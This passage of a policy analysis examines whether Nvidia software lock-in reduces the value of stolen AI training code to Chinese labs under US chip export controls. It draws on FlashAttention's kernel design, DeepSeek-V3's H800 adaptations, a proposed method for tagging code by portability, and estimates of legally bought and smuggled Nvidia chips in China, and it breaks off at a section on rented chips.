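# Nvidia lock-in, chip export controls and the protection of AI training code

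## Training code, Nvidia chips and the claim that links them

Nvidia lock-in is the time, money and performance lost in moving software from Nvidia's chips to another maker's. Analysts usually discuss it as a commercial advantage because it keeps Nvidia's customers from leaving, but it may also affect national security. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and American AI companies try to protect their software from thieves, including Chinese intelligence services. Much of that software runs well only on Nvidia chips, so a thief without them may gain less from stealing it. If so, the chip restrictions and the companies' code security would reinforce each other.

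### How code comes to depend on a chip

A training codebase is the software a developer uses to turn data and computing power into a finished AI model. It includes the definition of the model, the programs that clean and feed in the data, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that store what it has learned), and the scripts that spread the work over thousands of chips and restart it when one fails. Most of the arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers. Ordinary processors do this too slowly, so developers use accelerators, which are chips designed for the arithmetic of AI models. Accelerators include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on guarding model weights, puts Nvidia's share of the accelerator market at about 92 percent.

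A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on an accelerator. Its speed depends largely on how it handles memory. An accelerator has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one beside the arithmetic units. A good kernel copies a block of data into the fast memory and does as much work on it as possible before fetching the next. The best block size depends on the chip. FlashAttention, a public kernel for the step in which a language model relates each word to the others, gets its speed this way. The idea of using the slow memory less often is a portable insight that helps on any chip once somebody reimplements it, but the kernel itself is hardware-specific code.

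Programmers write kernels for Nvidia chips in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which works only with the company's GPUs and includes libraries of ready-made kernels. McMahon, in *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*, traces CUDA's hold to 18 years of effort after its release in 2007, during which Nvidia gave the platform away and helped scientists convert their programs. AI researchers now usually write Python in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls a CUDA kernel for each operation, so few write CUDA themselves. Huawei's counterpart to CUDA is CANN, and an adapter named torch_npu lets PyTorch use CANN to run operations on Huawei's Ascend chips.

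A researcher can in principle run the same Python on either chip, but the program stops, or switches to a slow substitute, wherever it needs an operation for which nobody has written an Ascend kernel. A lab's own CUDA kernels do not run on Ascend, so somebody has to rewrite them. Code that does run may be slow because its programmers split the work to suit Nvidia's memory and network. Updates can cause further problems because torch_npu is outside PyTorch's main codebase, and PyTorch's developers do not automatically test their changes against it. McMahon quotes an intern at a Chinese company who had trained models on the Ascend 910B for six months and called the work "a road full of pitfalls." That was in February 2025, and Huawei has updated CANN since then.

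Training code can lock its users into chips other than Nvidia's. A thief who stole code written for Google's TPUs, for example, would be tied to TPUs. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, notes that Google and Amazon are making more of their own chips to meet demand from American labs.

### Two measures

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into the model's own calculations. Training takes roughly six operations for each of the model's parameters (another word for its weights) and each token, or word fragment, of text. So

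MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × theoretical speed of each).

For example, a model with 70 billion parameters might train on 1,000 chips at a million tokens a second. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the model needs 6 × 70 billion × 1 million, or 420,000 trillion, operations a second. If each chip has a theoretical speed of 1,000 trillion operations a second, together they could do 1,000,000 trillion, so the model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is 42 percent. The chips spend the rest of their capacity waiting for memory or other chips and repeating work.

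An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100, a chip whose theoretical speed is close to the 1,000 trillion operations per second in that example. If another maker's chip has a theoretical speed of 800 trillion, it counts as 0.8 H100e, and 10,000 of them make 8,000 H100e. This count doesn't account for software. Suppose a lab's code reaches an MFU of 40 percent on H100s but only 20 percent on the other chip. The 8,000 H100e then do the work of 4,000 H100s, and the lost half is a measure of lock-in. Better kernels for the other chip would recover some of that loss, but engineers would need time to write them.

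### Why governments guard chips and labs guard code

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has revised the rules repeatedly. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a think-tank study, the controls target advanced AI rather than semiconductors as such, on the reasoning that the best models need enormous computing power to train and a shortage of chips should therefore hold them back. Chips are also easier to control than algorithms or data because they are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares them to fissile material for this reason. But *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal against chip trafficking, points out that the rules govern sales and do not verify where a chip ends up. The purpose of the controls has also become less clear. After the government eased the rules for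 one class of Nvidia chip in January 2026, IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) asked what end state the controls should reach and how to measure success.

Developers subject to chip controls can still build better models by using each chip more efficiently. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. A rival who steals the techniques gets such gains without paying for the research.

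This is why labs worry about code as well as weights. Someone who steals the weights can run that model at once, while someone who steals the training code gets no model but may learn how to build this one and its successors. The most valuable secrets can also be very small. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that some secrets worth $100 million are just a few lines of code, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Warns of Chinese Espionage Threats*. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, supposes that a thief of algorithmic secrets needs to extract about a kilobyte a month, against two terabytes for weights. (Dean calls this a factor of about a million, but the figures give two billion.) Secrets this compact are ideas, which mostly carry over from one chip to another, whereas a library of tuned kernels takes far more than a kilobyte. Lock-in may well give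 the least protection to the secrets that are easiest to steal.

Thefts and leaks do happen. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages of confidential information, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The material included TPU instruction sets, software that schedules work across Google's clusters, and information on its GPU machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing GPU and TPU trade secrets*. So people do steal hardware-specific material, even when much of it concerns chips other than Nvidia's. In September 2026 security researchers got into OpenAI's code repository with the help of Claude, Deutscher (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access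 to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude*. The same month somebody offered code for sale that resembled an earlier leak from the French developer Mistral. Mistral denied a new breach, according to Amir (2026) in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*.

### The claim in two parts

The argument that connects chips to code consists of two claims, and it is best to keep them apart.

- **The lock-in claim:** stolen Nvidia-tuned code mainly helps rivals who have Nvidia chips.
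- **The reinforcement claim:** chip controls and code security therefore each make the other more effective. Fewer Nvidia chips lower the value of stolen code, and secure code lowers the value of smuggled, stockpiled or rented chips.

Having Nvidia chips must include renting them. MSPoweruser's *Chinese AI Firms Fly Hard Drives, Tap Foreign Nvidia Servers* retells a Wall Street Journal report about four Chinese engineers who carried 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia in suitcases, trained a model on about 300 rented Nvidia servers, and took the result home. One company had first spent more than two months preparing its data and optimizing its training code. A firm in that position could use stolen Nvidia-tuned code immediately.

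The lock-in claim can be true while the reinforcement claim is weak. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival has 100,000 Nvidia chips, and that stolen kernels make training on them 10 percent faster but do nothing on any other chip. The lock-in claim then holds completely, and the theft is worth 10,000 extra chips. If tighter controls take away 10,000 of the rival's chips, the kernels are worth only 9,000, so the rival loses 10,000 chips directly and the equivalent of 1,000 more through the code. Similarly, security that prevents the theft reduces the value of each smuggled chip from 1.1 to 1. This reinforcement is small compared with the direct effect of the controls. If the kernels had doubled the speed of training, the indirect loss would have equaled the direct one. The size of the reinforcement therefore depends largely on how much faster the stolen code is than what the rival would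 otherwise run.

That margin may be small. CUDA and FlashAttention are free to download, so securing a lab's code denies rivals only the advantage of its private kernels over the public ones. A rival that can easily port code (change it so that it runs correctly and fast on a different chip) could also transfer that advantage to its own hardware, regardless of its supply of Nvidia chips. And if most of the value of a stolen codebase lies in insights that apply to other chips too, lock-in affects only the rest.

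Even if lock-in did not exist, chip controls would reduce the absolute value of stealing a portable training insight. An insight that makes training 50 percent more efficient gives a rival with many chips more extra computing than a rival with few, whoever made the chips. This argument is easy to confuse with the argument from lock-in.

### The nearest published statements

No published author seems to have stated the whole claim. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues come closest to stating the lock-in half. Most of their report concerns security levels for algorithmic insights, but they also name two properties that affect how valuable an insight is to an adversary. These are shelf life, or how long a secret stays useful, and transferability, which includes how easily the insight ports across hardware architectures. They suggest that niche techniques might be less attractive targets. They add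 that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to use it.

These remarks are consistent with the lock-in claim but do not establish it. Having enough computing power depends on quantity, so a rival with a very large stock of Ascend chips might have enough. The RAND team also does not try to measure the impact of any particular theft. Some of its points count against the claim. A thief who cannot use an insight might sell it to somebody who can, and stolen algorithms might offset a disadvantage in hardware. As an example of this offset, the team cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models came close to leading American ones with about a tenth of the computing power. However, DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips, so its success shows that good software can make up for having fewer chips but is not evidence about other makes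 of chip.

The nearest statement of the reinforcement half comes from Anthropic, an interested party that competes with Chinese labs and wants tighter controls. It argues that less computing power would also impair distillation attacks, in which a lab trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's, because distillation needs a minimum of computing power to work. It calls algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it." This argument applies the reinforcement claim to a different kind of theft and concerns computing power in general.

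In *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that export controls perhaps triple the cost of computing for Chinese labs, while American labs leak secrets worth a threefold gain in efficiency. On those numbers, the leaks cancel out the controls, which is a good reason to secure the code. It is a weaker reason to expect chip controls and code security to reinforce each other, because the stolen secrets would triple a lab's efficiency however many chips it had.

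Lock-in comes up more often in a different debate, about whether selling chips to China would tie Chinese developers to American software. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) attributes the hope that it would to the White House, and rejects it.

The step from lock-in to reinforcement is thus an inference, and it needs evidence at several points. Someone deciding what to protect has to answer these questions, in this order:

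1. Which parts of the codebase work well only on Nvidia chips, and which contain ideas that would help on any chip?
2. How many Nvidia chips can the rival use, counting those it owns, smuggles and rents?
3. What would it cost the rival to move the code to other chips, and how much of that cost can AI coding tools remove?
4. What would theft add to the code that the rival could write itself or download, and does the answer change with its supply of Nvidia chips?
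5. Which codebases should the lab protect most heavily?
6. What should a government do about chips, about code, or about both together?

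## Sorting a codebase by how tightly it is tied to Nvidia chips

A training codebase has roughly five layers, which depend on Nvidia's chips to very different degrees. The lowest is the kernels, written in CUDA or in PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language. Communication code moves data between chips, and the training framework divides the model and the work among them. The model definition specifies the network's parts and how they connect. The recipe covers the mixture of training data, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and the code for post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant.

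| Layer | What happens on another maker's chip | What a reader learns without running it |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels | They do not run. Somebody has to rewrite them for the new chip's memory and instructions. | Which operations were worth speeding up, and how |
| Communication | Standard requests, such as adding up numbers across all chips, carry over to the other maker's library. Custom routines need a rewrite. | How the lab hides the time that chips spend waiting for each other |
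| Training framework | Most of it runs once its calls to the lower layers have replacements. The division of work needs retuning. | How to split a large model over thousands of chips and recover from failures |
| Model definition | It runs if the new chip's software has every operation it uses. | Nearly everything |
| Recipe | Settings and data mixture stay as they are. Reinforcement learning also needs a fast way to run the model. | Nearly everything, often from a few lines |

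These entries are inferred from how each layer works and don't cover what Chinese labs have spent in practice to rewrite such code. Reinforcement learning code is the hardest to place. The model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the training code adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) calls the speed of generating those answers a critical bottleneck. The practice problems and scoring rules are portable, but the engine that generates the answers depends on its own kernels.

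The layers also overlap more than a table can show. For example, a model definition may contain a limit that somebody chose because of a slow network.

### FlashAttention: a portable idea in hardware-specific code

Attention starts from three tables of numbers called queries (Q), keys (K) and values (V), each with one row per token. The chip computes

S = QKᵀ, P = softmax(S), O = PV.

S holds a score for every pair of tokens, so a text of N tokens needs N² scores. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row, which gives positive weights that add up to 1 across the row. A standard program writes S to the accelerator's slow memory, reads it back to compute the softmax, writes the resulting weights, P, and reads those back too.

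Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, avoided these trips by working in tiles. Their kernel loads a block of each table into the fast memory, does all three steps there, and never writes S out. The difficulty is that softmax needs the total of a whole row, and the kernel sees only one block of the row at a time. It therefore keeps two running figures per row: the largest score so far, m, and the sum ℓ of the exponentials measured relative to m. When the next block brings its own figures m′ and ℓ′, the new maximum M is the larger of m and m′, and the new sum is

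e^(m−M) ℓ + e^(m′−M) ℓ′.

The kernel rescales its partial output in the same way, and the result is exact after the last block. When training needs the scores again to work out how to adjust the weights, the kernel recomputes them, which is faster than fetching them from slow memory. On an Nvidia A100 running a mid-sized GPT-2 model, arithmetic rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

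This method depends on the chip mainly because the size of the fast memory sets the size of the tiles. The kernel is more closely tied to the chip. Dao and colleagues wrote it in CUDA and warned that such implementations might not transfer even from one GPU architecture to another.

Within two years they had an example. The second version of FlashAttention reached only 35 percent of the theoretical speed of the H100, a chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation, while good matrix-multiplication kernels reached 80 to 90 percent. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024), in *FlashAttention-3*, raised attention to as much as 75 percent by redesigning it around features that Hopper had introduced:

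1. **Copying in the background.** Hopper has a separate unit, the Tensor Memory Accelerator (TMA), that moves blocks between slow and fast memory. A single thread can start a copy. FlashAttention-3 therefore has some groups of threads that only order copies and others that only compute.
2. **Moving registers.** Registers are the tiny stores that threads work from. A Hopper instruction named setmaxnreg lets the copying threads give up registers to the computing threads, which need more of them.
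3. **Multiplying in the background.** Hopper's matrix instruction, WGMMA, reads its inputs directly from fast memory and lets the threads do other work while the tensor cores (the chip's matrix-multiplication units) are busy.
4. **Taking turns.** The threads use that time for softmax. An H100 does 989 trillion matrix operations a second but only 3.9 trillion exponentials. In a typical case attention needs 512 matrix operations for each exponential, so the exponentials take about half as long as the multiplication. Two groups of threads alternate, one doing softmax while the other multiplies. This raised the speed in one test from 570 trillion operations a second to between 620 and 640 trillion.
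5. **Using 8-bit numbers.** Hopper multiplies numbers in the 8-bit format FP8 twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but the FP8 instruction accepts only one arrangement of the data in memory. The kernel has to rearrange V as it goes and shuffle the contents of its registers to match.

The kernel calls these units, so it can't run on a chip without them. *Sim-FA* (2026) notes that programmers settle the final block sizes and the number of overlapping stages by timing the kernel on the chip, so even these constants are specific to the H100. Yet Shah and colleagues write that the algorithm works on any GPU with good enough background execution and low-precision arithmetic, and they expect the techniques to help on other accelerators. They didn't test this. If they are right, an engineer with only Huawei chips could reuse the plan of FlashAttention-3 (separating copying from computing, and computing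 the exponentials during the multiplication) but would have to write the kernel from scratch.

### Lock-in between Nvidia generations

CUDA's reputation for compatibility rests on a design decision Nvidia made early, that new GPUs should run programs written for old ones without modification. That holds for ordinary code. The fastest kernels give it up, because each generation has its own instructions for loading and multiplying data. A table on gau-nernst's programming blog gives the instruction names, to which example chips are added here:

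| Generation | Example chips | Loads data with | Multiplies with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | cp.async | mma |
| Hopper | H100, H800, H20 | cp.async.bulk.tensor (TMA) | wgmma.mma_async |
| Blackwell | B200 | cp.async.bulk.tensor (TMA) | tcgen05.mma |

Code that uses Hopper's special features has to be compiled for Hopper alone. Nvidia says the compiled code won't run on any later architecture, and its *Blackwell Compatibility Guide* lists it as unsupported on Blackwell. Recompiling for Blackwell doesn't help if the kernel contains WGMMA instructions, which Blackwell lacks.

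The relative speeds of a chip's operations also change between generations. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) point out that Blackwell's B200 doubled Hopper's matrix speed per processor block and clock cycle but computes exponentials no faster. By their figures, the multiplication for one standard tile of attention takes 2,048 cycles on Hopper and 1,024 on a B200, while the exponentials take 1,024 on both. A schedule that easily fitted the exponentials into the multiplication time on Hopper therefore has no slack on a B200. To relieve this, they computed some of the exponentials with an approximate formula on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units. They also rebuilt the kernel around tensor memory, a new store beside the tensor cores. The new kernel reached 71 percent of the B200's theoretical speed and ran up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's own library. The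 approximation may not stay useful for long, since the later B300 computes exponentials twice as fast.

Chips within one generation also differ. Nvidia's consumer Blackwell chips lack the tensor memory of the data-center versions, and kernels written for the consumer chips cannot take full advantage of the data-center chips, according to *MpFA* (2026).

Nvidia promises that old code will run on new chips, but not that new code will run on old chips. For theft, this limit is what matters most, because a rival under export controls will often have older chips than the lab it steals from. A kernel built on tensor memory and tcgen05 instructions cannot run on an A100, an H800 or an H20, so an American lab's newest kernels may be nearly useless even to a rival with a large stock of Nvidia hardware. This protection is incomplete, because repositories keep their history and a lab that trained on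 Hopper chips two years ago probably still stores the kernels it used.

Cut-down chips from the right generation are less of an obstacle. The H20 is a Hopper chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with export rules, so it can load Hopper kernels. But Nvidia cut its matrix speed heavily, so a schedule designed to keep very fast tensor cores busy should help less on it.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the H800

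The H800 was an earlier export-compliant version of the H100. Nvidia kept the Hopper design but cut the bandwidth of NVLink, the connection between GPUs in the same server, from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips and described the engineering in unusual detail in a technical report (DeepSeek, 2024) and a later paper by Zhao and colleagues. Together, the two papers show how one chip can shape both the low-level and high-level parts of a codebase.

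V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, with most of its 671 billion parameters in small sub-networks called experts. Each mixture-of-experts layer sends a token to only 8 of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share. Because the experts sit on different GPUs, the chips constantly have to exchange data, and without countermeasures they would spend about as long communicating as computing.

The clearest effect of the H800 is that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training. Many labs use this method, which splits each matrix across several chips that then exchange results at every layer. Zhao and colleagues found it inefficient with the H800's reduced NVLink bandwidth. DeepSeek instead used a schedule called DualPipe, which gives different layers to different chips and overlaps one batch's communication with another's computation.

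A second adaptation changed the model definition. Data travels between servers over InfiniBand, which offers each GPU about 50 gigabytes a second, against about 160 in practice over NVLink, which connects the H800s within a server. If a token's eight experts were on eight servers, it would have to cross the slower network eight times. DeepSeek therefore restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. The token crosses InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink carries it to the right GPUs inside. Zhao and colleagues present this as an adaptation to the H800, but the export cut doesn't fully explain it, because the restriction would also save time on an uncut H100, which has a faster NVLink and can use the same InfiniBand. The restriction depends on grouping GPUs into servers with a slow network between them. The exact numbers depend on the H800. DeepSeek calculated that a token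 could use an average of 3.2 experts per server without adding communication time, which is the ratio of 160 to 50.

The communication kernels are the most hardware-specific part. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the H800's 132 processor blocks for moving data, wrote custom PTX instructions, and automatically tuned the size of each data chunk to avoid interfering with the other blocks.

Other choices suited Hopper chips in general and had nothing to do with export rules. When Hopper's tensor cores add up FP8 products, they keep only about 14 bits of precision, which produced errors of nearly 2 percent in one of DeepSeek's tests. The engineers got around this by moving the partial sums to more precise units after every 128 elements, a step that would waste time on a chip without the defect. They also gave each small group of numbers its own scaling factor, so that one extreme value wouldn't reduce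 the precision of the rest. That idea is far less tied to Hopper, and Nvidia built support for a similar scheme into Blackwell.

Much of the remaining code isn't tied to any particular chip. DeepSeek balances the load across experts by adding a small bias to each expert's score. It lowers the bias after a training step in which the expert was overloaded and raises it after one in which the expert was underloaded. The learning rate rises to 0.00022 over the first 2,000 steps, stays there until the model has trained on 10 trillion tokens, then falls along a stated curve. Anyone can copy these settings into another framework in an afternoon.

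Others have already reused DeepSeek's ideas without its code. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that later work found DualPipe doesn't need to feed data from both ends of the chain of chips, the feature that forced DeepSeek to keep two copies of the model's parameters. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes DeepSeek's methods for running its models on H800s as "valuable references" for running them on Huawei's system. Running finished models is easier than training them, but this example shows insights from work on Nvidia chips being used on Huawei's Ascend chips without the Nvidia kernels.

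DeepSeek's experience also suggests what would happen if a rival with H800s stole code from a lab that trains on uncut chips and depends on tensor parallelism. The code would run, but slowly, for the same reason that DeepSeek gave up tensor parallelism. Newer systems widen the gap. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a typical exchange between experts takes 121 microseconds over InfiniBand but under 7 in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a system that links 72 Blackwell GPUs by NVLink. A lab designing a model for that system could send tokens to experts almost anywhere within it. A rival with older servers would have to change the model as well as the kernels.

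### Reading the chip from the code

Because code depends on chips in these ways, an outsider can often work out which chips it was meant for. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, did this with Hunyuan-Large, a language model whose training code the Chinese company Tencent had published. They worked by elimination:

1. The training script uses NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs. They took this to rule out AMD, the only other chipmaker they considered.
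2. The settings call for bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia GPUs have supported for training only since Ampere. That removed older Nvidia chips.
3. The script turns on GPUDirect RDMA, which lets GPUs in different servers exchange data without going through the main processor. Nvidia limits the feature to data-center GPUs, so consumer cards dropped out.

This left a handful of modern data-center chips, including the A100, H100 and H20, and the code could not narrow the list further. The project's README file identified the H20 as the chip Tencent had used.

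In the first step, finding the word "nccl" in a script doesn't prove that the chips came from Nvidia, because AMD's communication library copies NCCL's interface and PyTorch uses the same name for both. Published settings also show only what the code was prepared for, and a company can edit its code before releasing it. The method would work better on stolen code than on published code, because a private repository is more likely to contain custom kernels. A single wgmma instruction in one of those kernels would have shown that it was written for Hopper rather than Ampere.

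A lab can make a first list of the hardware a thief would need by searching its own repository for the same clues: instructions specific to a chip generation, NCCL settings and fixed assumptions about servers.

### Tagging the modules

Nobody appears to have published a standard method for sorting code this way, but the examples suggest one:

1. Divide the repository into modules that each do one job, such as a kernel, a scheduler, a model file or a data-mixing script.
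2. List the chip features that each module names or assumes, including instructions, libraries, number formats, block sizes, GPUs per server and link speeds.
3. Tag the code as *hardware-specific* if somebody would have to rewrite it for another chip, *adaptable* if it would work after new library calls and some retuning, or *portable* if it would work as it stands.
4. Write down the module's main idea in a sentence or two and tag the idea separately. FlashAttention-3's code is hardware-specific, but its plan for hiding the exponentials is adaptable. DeepSeek's fix for 14-bit sums is hardware-specific both as code and as an idea.
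5. Run the modules on a second type of chip and correct the tags.

The last step matters because engineers forget what they have assumed. A module that fails to compile is easy to tag. If a module runs at half the expected MFU, an engineer has to spend some time tuning it to see whether the speed comes back. The hardest failure to notice is a module that runs fast but trains a slightly worse model because the new chip rounds numbers differently. To catch it, the lab can train a small model on both chips and compare the losses (the model's prediction errors). DeepSeek similarly compared FP8 with 16-bit training on smaller models, and the losses stayed within 0.25 percent of each other.

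What the test can find depends on which second chip the lab uses. An older Nvidia GPU reveals code tied to one generation, and a TPU or Trainium reveals code tied to Nvidia. Neither shows exactly what would break on an Ascend, whose software has its own gaps, so a lab without an Ascend should treat its tags as estimates. It should also date the tags, because AI coding tools may soon reduce the work needed to move the code.

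Judging a codebase by its line count is an easy mistake. Kernels are long because they contain explicit instructions for every copy and every wait, while DeepSeek's entire learning-rate schedule fits in a short paragraph. A repository could therefore look mostly tied to Nvidia even if the few portable lines held most of its value to a rival. Giving the whole repository a single tag would also hide the value of those lines.

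Programming language is also a poor guide. Zadouri and colleagues wrote FlashAttention-4 entirely in a language embedded in Python, but the kernel is still designed around Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Checking that code runs isn't enough either, since the second FlashAttention ran on the H100 at only about a third of the chip's top speed. Tags should name the chip generation and any assumptions about the links between chips, because "Nvidia" alone is too coarse when the rival's Nvidia chips are mostly H20s.

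## Counting the Nvidia chips a rival can use

Hardware-specific code helps only a rival who has the right chips. Chinese developers buy Nvidia chips under license, keep using ones they bought before a rule changed, smuggle them, or rent time on them in data centers abroad. At the end of 2025, Nvidia chips supplied about two-thirds of the computing power available to Chinese companies, but the evidence fits anything from half to 86 percent. Nobody seems to have published this share, so the two-thirds figure comes from adding up estimates for each channel. Renting is the largest channel and the one analysts know least about.

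### The rules since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the American chip export rules. It rates chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

| Date | What changed | Effect on supply |
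|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts chips that combine high speed with fast links to other chips. | A100 and H100 sales to China stop. Nvidia designs the A800 and H800, with slower links. |
| November 17, 2023 | Tighter limits take effect and cover Chinese companies' units abroad. | A800 and H800 sales stop. Nvidia designs the much slower H20. |
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a license too. | H20 sales stop. Washington relents in July, but China then restricts imports. |
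| January 15, 2026 | BIS starts to judge applications for the H200 case by case. | Some H200s reach China. |
| November 19, 2026 | Chips for data centers that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies need a license. | Existing services have 90 days to get one. |

Nvidia responded to each of the first two rules with chips that fell just inside the new limits, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a count of Chinese chips by the newsletter ChinaTalk. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that the 2023 rule also created a worldwide licensing requirement for certain companies based on where they are headquartered. BIS repeated this in its May 2026 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia,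 for example, needs a license just as its parent does. But a Malaysian company could still buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese one, an arrangement the November 2026 rule addresses.

The broader AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

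### Chips that China bought legally

The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets exporters apply to sell China chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It has been in force since January 15, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The exporter has to certify that American customers won't wait longer for their orders and that shipments to China and Macau won't exceed half of the product's shipments to American customers. An independent American laboratory tests samples of the chips, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses them remotely. Faster chips, including all of Nvidia's data-center Blackwells, still face a presumption of denial.

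Few H200s have reached China. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote an early estimate of chip smuggling for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), puts the number at about 40,000 since Washington allowed the sales in December 2025. That is about 40,000 H100-equivalents (H100e).

Chinese companies' older stock is about eleven times as large. The rules restrict new sales and don't take back chips that a company already owns, so each tightening left a stockpile behind. ChinaTalk's count, which uses data from the research organization Epoch AI, gives these totals:

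| Chip | Generation | Legal sales ended | Number bought | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Ampere | 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | Ampere | 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | Hopper | 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | Hopper | 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

These chips add up to about 441,000 H100e. AMD chips add about 22,000 more, and the 90 percent range for all legal imports is 395,000 to 570,000. This is the most reliable estimate in the field because it rests largely on the sellers' financial filings. The A100 figure is the least certain, since Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and had no special version for China. ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have since failed.

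More than three-quarters of this stock, measured in H100e, is Hopper hardware and can run kernels written for the H100.

### Smuggled chips

Smugglers bring chips into China that BIS will not license for export. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so vendors there trade fairly openly, and reporters have found dozens of them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) bases one of its two separate estimates of the chips smuggled through 2025 on this market.

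The first estimate counts chips at the point where they leave the legitimate supply chain. Epoch listed the cases in indictments and press investigations, which involved about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Nearly 90 percent of this total comes from two cases, one involving the cloud company Megaspeed and the other the American server maker Supermicro, whose employees prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Epoch then reduced the total because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. Finally, it scaled the result up to account for undiscovered cases, which gave a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

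The second estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use a broker. The result is 700,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch combined the two estimates into a median of 660,000 and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch assumes about a quarter, by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. Multiplying the alleged total by four would give more than a million H100e. Epoch's first estimate is about half that because it discounts unproven cases, and its model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed smuggled nothing.

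ChinaTalk's median estimate is lower, at 452,000 H100e, with a range of 193,500 to 1.35 million. Much of the gap exists because Epoch assumes more Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100e. Both estimates draw on the CNAS estimate for 2024, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk's figure is also sensitive to news of individual cases. The Supermicro case alone raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

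Customs records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, use similar gaps and note that part of the mismatch is normal. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers. Their evidence for AI chips is the average price of the servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia, which is $350,000 to $450,000 each.

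Using private data, Nanos and colleagues conclude that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million H100s, or more H100e if many of the chips are Blackwells. Their estimate is above Epoch's median but within its range, and it probably includes chips that arrived in 2026.

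### Rented chips

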